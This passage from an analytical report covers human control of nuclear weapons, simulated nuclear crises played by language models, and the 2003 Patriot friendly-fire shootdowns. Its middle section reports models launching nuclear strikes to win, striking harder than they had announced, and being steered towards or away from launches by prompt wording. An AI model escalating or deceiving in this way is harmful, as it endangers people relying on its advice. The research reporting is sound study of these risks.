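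The text even mentions the Biden–Xi statement and quotes the promise that Britain and France had made. After the committee vote in October, France explained the vote of all three Western powers in its *Explanation of vote* (2025). The three countries argued that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and repeated their promise to keep people in control.

The complaint that the resolution lacks balance has some basis. Its only passage on the benefits of AI is mainly about disarmament, for example using AI to verify that a state has given up its weapons, and doesn't mention better early warning or safer warheads. But other governments had the same complaint and did not vote against the text. Australia voted for it, and Japan abstained, as did many others. Lack of balance therefore seems a weak reason for states that agreed with the central demand to vote against the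 resolution.

The scope of that demand may have mattered too. The three powers had promised human involvement in actions critical to a nuclear decision, whereas the resolution demands control and oversight over entire command systems. On a strict reading, that could include a program that schedules repairs. But the three governments did not give this as a reason, and the word "informing" in their own pledge already extends it to much of what the resolution covers.

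The United States was also growing more hostile to UN involvement in AI. At the same session it opposed a broader resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's warning that the broader text could lead to "a global governance regime" for AI. This hostility may help explain the American vote on the nuclear text, but not the British and French votes, since neither country opposed the broader resolution.

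Russia objected to the whole approach. According to the automatic record in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that states should not separate AI in nuclear systems from the wider balance of strategic forces, and that nuclear-armed states should be the main participants in any discussion. He called the text premature because countries had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any commitment would be open to many interpretations. The table of pledges supports his last point. But the resolution called for states to develop common understandings, which might settle the definitions.

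Mexico had tried to win these countries over by consulting them from July and proposing a text that created no new body and cost nothing. Egypt, which voted for the resolution, regretted in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that the draft had lost much of its ambition during these talks and that the nuclear states had still not supported it. Switzerland also voted in favour, but thought the text was too vague about what human control of nuclear weapons requires and what states should do next. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian research institute, describes the resolution as a cautious step held back by rivalry and uneven commitments.

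The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026. Before then, governments discussed military AI at informal UN meetings in Geneva. They mostly discussed conventional war, but many participants insisted that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

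The 2026 NPT conference offered another chance for a shared commitment, since all five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty are parties to it and several had restated their pledges in reports beforehand. The conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so the pledges remained separate national statements.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could increase the risks. Their declaration is closer to the 2022 paper than to the Biden–Xi statement because it includes early warning. But none of the parties has nuclear weapons, and all nine states that do stayed away from the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control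 of all weapons*.

### Whether anyone could check

It is harder to verify whether a person or a program approves a launch than to verify the number of missiles and silos, which inspectors can count and satellites can photograph. Launch approval depends on software and procedures inside closed command posts. No state is likely to show a rival its nuclear command software, because the rival could search it for weaknesses. Even a full inspection would give little lasting assurance, because an operator could switch the system to another mode or install a new version soon after the inspectors left.

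Researchers still disagree about how much Perimeter does automatically, even after interviewing people who worked on it. An inspector trying to verify human control of a newer system would face the same difficulty, without retired officers willing to discuss it.

The easiest thing for a state to demonstrate would be that a launch requires human action. It could show visitors that a missile's firing circuit stays open until two officers turn their keys. It would have to let foreigners into a launch centre, and they could not be sure that there was no second circuit, but the visit would provide some evidence that the state was keeping a promise like section 1638. Nobody could demonstrate in the same way that people had properly examined a warning or understood the advice they passed on. The broad promise to keep humans involved in "informing" a decision gives more protection than the narrow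 ones, but it is the hardest to verify.

Governments can check some of this at home. Congress questions the commanders of the nuclear forces, and its auditors investigated NORAD's computers after the false alarms. A written policy gives them a standard to apply and limits what engineers may build. Foreign governments learn something from public hearings and reports, though the most important details are secret. Russia and China publish much less about their nuclear forces than the United States does.

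An unverified pledge can still hold if nobody gains much by breaking it. A secret automatic launch system would add little to deterrence, though leaders might still want one to guarantee retaliation after their deaths. In a crisis, they might also hand more of the work to software because time was short, without ever deciding to abandon the pledge.

Shanahan warns that the mere belief that a state is reducing human oversight of its nuclear weapons could be destabilising. If China thought the United States had automated part of its nuclear response, it might put its own missiles on higher alert, even if the belief was wrong.

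States could reduce such suspicions without full verification. They could agree on which steps always need a person, tell one another how their officers check a warning, and give notice before adding AI to a warning system. Rivals could not confirm every statement, but they could compare what they were told with budgets, exercises and intelligence, and a state caught making a false statement would be embarrassed. According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 the major nuclear-armed states had no agreed definitions and were not holding active talks on how to carry out or enforce the principle of human control.

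## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The pledges to keep people in control of nuclear weapons still allow software to help write the advice a leader receives. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could be used for this. They learn from vast amounts of text to produce plausible answers to whatever a user types. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that developers are already building tools on such models to help senior officials plan for crises and draft possible responses.

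Researchers can't test language models in a real nuclear crisis, so they have asked the models to lead or advise countries in simulated ones. The results vary widely with the design of the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 launched nuclear weapons in almost every run of one experiment, but chose to use them in fewer than 2% of its answers in another.

### The experiments of 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in one of the first such experiments. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 days and chose their moves from 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. According to Elbaum and Panter, all five models escalated early, with no predictable pattern. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

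GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was also the only model without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. This suggests that such training reduces escalation, but one model without it is weak evidence.

In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the scenario. Few studies compare models with people in this way, but the game had no nuclear options.

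### A tournament of 21 games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in a longer game with a full range of nuclear options. He used GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models played the leaders of two invented states, Alpha and Beta, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads to Beta's 347, but Beta had a much larger army. On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time.

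The models chose from 30 actions, each with a score they could not see. Complete surrender scored −95, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike on a military target 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres 1,000. The side with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A threat to destroy cities had little effect on territory until one side had used a smaller nuclear weapon.

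These rules rewarded escalation. The models saw the actions only as verbal descriptions, but they saw how the territory changed after each turn and could learn from it. The game counted a nuclear exchange as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn.

Payne also added accidents to the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, including an alert or a threat, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

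### How often the models used nuclear weapons

The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat to destroy cities | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Signalling means alerts, deployments, tests and threats that do not involve firing at the enemy. Tactical use means a limited nuclear strike, usually on a military target. Payne found that both sides signalled in 20 of the 21 games (95%). He also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, which has caused some confusion.

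Both figures can be correct, because the first counts games in which both sides signalled and the second counts games in which at least one side used a nuclear weapon. The rates in the table are lower because they count each side separately. But the figure for use may be slightly too high, because Payne included every action that scored 450 or more, and two types of action in that range are only threats against cities. On three occasions, a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

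Press coverage mixed up some of these numbers. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), puts signalling at 95% in its headline but quotes Payne giving the same figure for tactical use. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75% of games, which is close to the average of the three models' separate rates. It also wrongly reports that no model deliberately started an all-out nuclear war. Gemini did so once, on the fourth turn of a game.

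Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* correctly counts three strategic strikes, but two of them were accidents. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning (950), one step below all-out war. In the other, it had chosen several tactical strikes (725), three steps below all-out war, and described them as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then raised both choices to all-out war (1,000).

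Payne set the accident rate himself, so the number of accidental wars is not evidence of how often real ones would happen. But the two cases illustrate the danger of operating near the top of the scale. Even the worst accident would have escalated a single limited strike (450) only to a threat against cities.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Opponents tended to interpret accidents as deliberate aggression. The models rarely seem to have considered that a frightening signal might be a mistake, as Petrov and the American officers of 1979 and 1980 did.

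Nuclear threats and strikes also rarely made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level actions, which include alerts and threats. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) applies that figure to nuclear use alone, but Payne reports lower figures for nuclear use, 18% in his main text and 14% in an appendix.

### Deadlines and unused concessions

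GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. With a deadline, its win rate against other models rose from 0% to 75%. When it was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral rights, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a tactical strike and won.

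Payne suggests that training had given GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint, which gave way once restraint meant certain defeat. He cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training records. The deadlines also came with different stories, including one in which "all options must be considered" to save the regime and another in which only decisive nuclear action could prevent destruction. A model might have escalated in response to those instructions even without a deadline.

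The mineral contest is better evidence for the effect of the deadline, because losing it meant economic decline rather than national destruction, and its instructions did not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still used them in both of its mineral contest matches. Payne says that GPT-5.2 held back in the scenario about an imminent nuclear attack when no deadline was enforced, but his list of open-ended games does not include that scenario. He accepts that some of his findings are uncertain because there were only 21 games.

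The models had eight ways to concede, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and never chose any of them. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose about 7% of the time. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have left the models unable to concede, or that they predicted any concession would ruin their reputation.

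The rules of Payne's game offer a simpler explanation. A side lost ground if it conceded while its opponent did something more forceful, and in several scenarios the models were warned that backing down would lead allies to defect or rivals to attack. Real leaders may get a concession in return for their own, as when the United States and the Soviet Union both withdrew missiles to end the Cuban crisis of 1962, but the game had no way to negotiate such a bargain.

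But the rules did not make nuclear war inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute about alliances, the game lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

The announcements also reveal a problem with using a model to predict an opponent. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but most of its nuclear-level actions were more extreme than it had announced. In one game against GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote that repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2 attacked instead, which ended the game.

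### The same question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used short questions instead of a long game. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, which supplies data for AI systems. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate in a crisis, and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

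The researchers put different real countries into each scenario and varied the wording, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the lowest rate, and GLM, also Chinese, had the highest. Almost all of the nuclear recommendations were for threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

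This seems to contradict Payne's results, but the two studies count different things. He counted a game if a model used nuclear weapons on any turn, and his games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model used them on 2% of turns, independently each time, the chance that it would do so at least once in 16 turns would be

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

That accounts for part of the gap, but Payne's models used nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games. The rest of the gap may come from his scoring rules, his deadlines and the way each side's escalation provoked the other.

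The models often gave inconsistent answers. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five on a particular question, and ten officers each ask it once, on average two would get that recommendation and eight would not, and they would discover this only by comparing answers.

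Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, with all five answers agreeing on 72% of prompts, but it was not always restrained. It chose no escalation more often than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Its restraint also varied by area. It never recommended that a state build nuclear weapons, but it refused to cooperate with arms control in 69% of its answers.

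Across all models, the share of nuclear options varied widely with the decision-maker's country. It was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. The experiment cannot show whether this variation reflects bias in the training data or real differences in policy. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some answers for China cited its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

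Changing the wording had a smaller effect. The researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

The fixed choices also left out some sensible answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19% of their answers on escalation and in 14 of 24 on arms control. In all 14, the models proposed cooperating under certain conditions, an option missing from the original list.

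### Prompts in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that a prompt's language can matter far more than those added sentences. Touchent gave nine models the same scenario in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Alpha had armed its nuclear weapons. Its opponent, Beta, had none and could not retaliate, so a launch guaranteed victory.

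In one version Alpha was losing badly, in another the sides were level, and in the third Alpha was certain to win anyway. Each model answered every version 30 times in each language. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics.

When Alpha was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese runs when Alpha was winning, but in every run of the other two versions, in both languages. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language, even when they had already won.

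To find the cause, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, using the version in which Alpha was winning.

| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of the reasoning had the larger effect. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often brought up moral duty and civilian deaths without any hint from the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, may have influenced the model, but its answers almost never mentioned either city. The wording chosen by the Claude model that translated the prompts may also have contributed. That wording cannot explain the difference between the two columns for the English prompt, where only the instruction about reasoning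 was translated.

Adding just an instruction to reason in English raised Claude's launch rate from 40% to 93%, even though the prompt and Claude's reasoning were already in English. An official who added a similar line to make the analysis more thorough could change the recommendation without meaning to.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, so its results show how much the design of a test matters.

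| Test | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues, crisis questions | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, opponent unable to retaliate | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on language and version |

These percentages measure different things, so averaging them would not give a general rate of nuclear use. A model's low rate on one test also does not guarantee a low rate on another.

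### Making a model more cautious

If small changes can make a model more aggressive, other small changes should be able to make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter tested this with a version of Rivera's game. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to escalate easily. They scored each country's escalation by its actions, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack.

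One change lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Another added a short instruction to the prompt. The researchers ran ten simulations for each change and compared them with the original game.

| Change | Fall in the average escalation score |
|---|---|
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| An instruction to weigh goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 28% |
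| A medium temperature (0.5 instead of 1) | 38% |
| A temperature close to zero | 48% |
| An instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 57% |

The instruction to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users with no technical training can control escalation at no cost.

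Their results show that high escalation scores are not a fixed property of a model. But they tested only one model in one scenario, and countries still escalated somewhat under every setting. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2's restraint encouraged opponents to take its territory, so a lower escalation score does not necessarily mean better advice.

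A low temperature mainly makes a model's recommendations more repeatable, whether they are safe or dangerous. Touchent's results show that instructions can also work in the opposite direction. An official who wanted support for a strike could ask for strong options and get them, perhaps without noticing how much the request had shaped the answer.

### From a game to real advice

A model's choices in a game have no real consequences, and it may simply continue the kind of story it has been given. Its training text includes Cold War strategy books that treat small nuclear weapons as usable. Touchent found that several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the question was a move in an academic game.

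This weakens any claim that the models would recommend nuclear war to a real president. However, officials would also use the models for exercises and hypothetical plans, where the request would look much like a game. An idea from such an exercise could end up in the president's book of war plans years before a crisis.

There is also little evidence of how people would behave in the same tests. None of the three 2026 experiments included human players. Leaders have avoided nuclear war since 1945, but they faced real consequences. People playing Payne's game might also fire nuclear weapons if that was how to win. Payne adds that the historical record may overstate human restraint, much as the record of false alarms may overstate human reliability. His experiment can show that the models often used nuclear weapons, but without human results it can't show that they did so more often than people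 would.

No government has said that it lets a language model decide on nuclear use, and Payne writes that nobody proposes it. A person would still decide whether to follow the model's advice, but automation bias makes them less likely to reject it when time is short. The model could also influence the decision by leaving out a compromise, much as the multiple-choice format did. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that often suggest nuclear threats could make them seem normal.

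None of these experiments measured how a model's advice influences human decisions, because none included a person making decisions with a model's help. A useful test would give some officials advice from a model and others the same information without it, then compare their choices. It would also have to use the complete system officials would have, since the system's documents, instructions and other software could change the model's answers.

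The developers have released stronger models since these tests. Newer models might follow instructions better or recognise more often that an escalation could be accidental, but greater ability would not by itself make them more cautious. Payne judged the reasoning of both Claude and GPT-5.2 sophisticated, yet both used nuclear weapons in most of their games.

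## Automated air defence and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Some air-defence systems can launch a missile unless a person stops them. One is Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the three people on board.

### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

According to CSIS's *Patriot*, 18 countries operate the system, and a typical battery has a radar, a control station for the crew and several launchers. When the radar detects an object, the computer tracks its speed, height and course. It then compares these with stored criteria to classify the object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile.

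The battery also sends a coded radio question called IFF, for "identification friend or foe". A friendly aircraft carries a transponder that should reply automatically. If it doesn't reply, the aircraft may be hostile, or its transponder may be broken. The crew also considers information from headquarters and other radars, and checks the rules on when it may shoot.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator halts it, which puts the human on the loop. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

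Patriot's engineers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping Soviet nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where traffic is much heavier and objects are easier to mistake for one another. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. It reversed that instruction in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step. In Hawley's account, Patriot's apparent success made the Army complacent, and it then reduced crew training and experience.

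Suppose a short-range ballistic missile falls at 1.5 kilometres a second and the radar detects it 100 kilometres away. It will land in 67 seconds. If the battery must fire at least 25 seconds before impact, the crew has about 40 seconds to recognise the missile, check for friendly aircraft and decide whether to fire.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The symbol on the battery crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply, so the crew fired. The missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

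The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were far too broad. They covered missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado on a normal approach to its base could meet these criteria.

The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Ground staff had tested it before take-off, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times, but some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for returning without a working transponder, but it did not help the crew because they thought theirs worked. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded to any interrogation signal during the mission.

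The battery could use two codes to check whether an aircraft was friendly. All coalition aircraft used a simple code called Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 settings into this battery, so it relied on the encrypted Mode 4. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. With a wider view of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

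The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the transponder failure. Its investigation concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A working transponder would have saved the aircraft, but transponders fail, and the British inquiry better explains why one failure was enough to cause two deaths.

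### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that there would be another check before any launch. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to "ready".

On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the others more believable. The command centre ordered a launch, and the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

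In Hawley's different account of the order, the officer in charge at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The officer had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. Because of a safeguard meant to give people more control, the order to prepare had the same effect as an order to shoot.

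Hawley also says that electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile on the radar, with no real object behind the track, and that the interceptor, searching for a missile with its own seeker, found the jet. Central Command's summary says that the batteries misidentified the jet itself, but does not explain how. Hawley knew the system intimately, but he was writing 14 years later, and the public record does not show which account is correct. If he is right, the second battery's report may have been very weak confirmation, because the same interference could have produced a false missile on both radars.

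The investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, on the grounds that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Central Command decided against any punishment. Hawley thought a reprimand would have been unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

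The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile can strike before the Air Force grants permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. The U.S. Army claims in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* that all nine engagements were successful.

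Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every missile Patriot engaged. As with nuclear warnings, even a small error rate was dangerous because real attacks were rare. Patriot wrongly engaged only about one in 20,000 flights, but those two mistakes made up 18% of its eleven engagements. If Iraq had fired 90 such missiles, the same two mistakes would have been 2% of the total.

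The board made three main recommendations about the shootdowns:

- The Pentagon should repair Mode 4 IFF, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft.
- Patriot needed better links with other sensors, such as surveillance aircraft and warships. The board found that a battery could be "very much alone".
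- Operators needed more oversight and control of what the battery did, which would require new software, displays and training.

The last recommendation is the hardest to carry out. The board accepted that a largely automatic system would be needed against a heavy missile attack, and it expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time. Operators would then have to make the most checks in the least time.

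The Army added satellite radios and improved the software that classifies objects. It also began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, was still recommending better operator training in fiscal 2017.

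Hawley doubts that training alone can solve the problem. An operator may watch a quiet screen for 23 hours and 59 minutes and then have one minute to overrule a machine that has nearly always been right. He concludes that an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

### The opposite mistake on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter.

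The ship's Aegis combat system recorded that the plane was climbing and sending a civilian transponder signal, but the crew had to read those data and decide what the plane was. Several of them believed it was descending towards the ship. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, therefore go somewhat too far when they write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew rejected this.

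Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the unjustified rejection of a machine's advice, the opposite of automation bias. The Vincennes is only a loose example, since its crew seems to have misread the data under stress more than deliberately overruled them. Still, telling crews to trust their computers less, which might have saved the Tornado, would not have saved the airliner that the Vincennes shot down.

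### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) tested how readily people follow such advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had to use features such as tail shape to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds.

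In most rounds, the participants answered and then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct. The participants could then change their answer, which they did 23% of the time.

People with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. The estimated chance was 25% for them, 20% for those with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the overconfidence of beginners. The differences are modest, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

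In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Agreed minus disagreed that AI is more accurate than people | +27 points | −7 points |

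(A separate comparison in the same study gives lower rates of changing answers, 11.6% for civilians and 6.5% for cadets, but a similar gap.)

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove it. The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation. Civilians scored barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to anyone else, while the cadets could do the task and needed advice less. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

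Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues count this as good judgement, and outside the experiment it usually would be, but the Patriot crews also had a thoroughly tested system and instructions to trust it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving the machine therefore reduces its errors but may make people less likely to catch the ones that remain.

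The experiment tested cadets rather than serving air-defence operators, and wrong answers in the 12-minute survey had no lethal consequences. It also could not reproduce hours of boredom before an alarm, or a second battery that seems to confirm the mistake.

### When two automated systems react to each other

In a third friendly-fire incident in 2003, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Nobody was hurt. Patriot crews were watching for missiles that attack radars, and pilots were watching for radars that guide missiles, so each group's precautions could look like a threat to the other.

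If both sides in a conflict automated such reactions, they might start or widen a fight before anyone understood what was happening. In this invented example, two rival states, East and West, have set their coastal defences to automatic during a crisis.

| Time | What happens | How the other side's software classifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A Western drone loses its navigation signal and turns towards an Eastern ship | Incoming missile |
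| 10 seconds | The ship shoots down the drone, and its radar locks on to a Western patrol aircraft | Attack on the aircraft |
| 25 seconds | A Western shore battery fires at the ship | Attack on the ship |
| 45 seconds | Eastern ships fire at the battery | Attack on Western territory |
| 70 seconds | Western batteries fire at every Eastern ship in range | General attack |

Each system has followed a rule of self-defence, and neither government has decided to fight. An officer who needed two minutes to learn that the drone was lost would find out after the fifth move. By then there would have been real attacks and probably deaths, so the explanation might no longer stop the fighting.

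Whether such an exchange grows depends on how many shots each shot provokes. If each shot provokes k more on average, one mistaken shot leads to an average of kⁿ shots in the nth round of replies. If k is 1.5 and each round takes 15 seconds, the sixth round comes after 90 seconds and has about eleven shots. If k is 0.5, the exchange usually ends after one or two shots.

The main weakness of the argument, when applied to air defence alone, is that Patriot's interceptors hit objects in the air. Once the first drone was down, two such batteries facing each other across a border would have nothing left to shoot at, so k would be close to zero. The danger comes from systems that automatically fire back at ships, launchers or radars. States could keep k low by limiting how many shots a system may fire before a person must approve more, though a commander who expected a mass attack would be reluctant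 to accept a low limit.

A 2020 report by the American research institute RAND, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, describes a wargame about a near-future confrontation in East Asia with autonomous weapons in wide use. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines in order to show resolve, which suggests that governments might switch their weapons to automatic operation during a crisis, when a mistake would matter most.

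The game is weak evidence of how likely this is, because the machines were imaginary and their reactions depended on what the designers and players assumed about them. It also does not show that people would have done better. In 2003, a person had a minute to think before a Patriot missile shot down the Tornado and killed its crew.

### Interceptors in orbit

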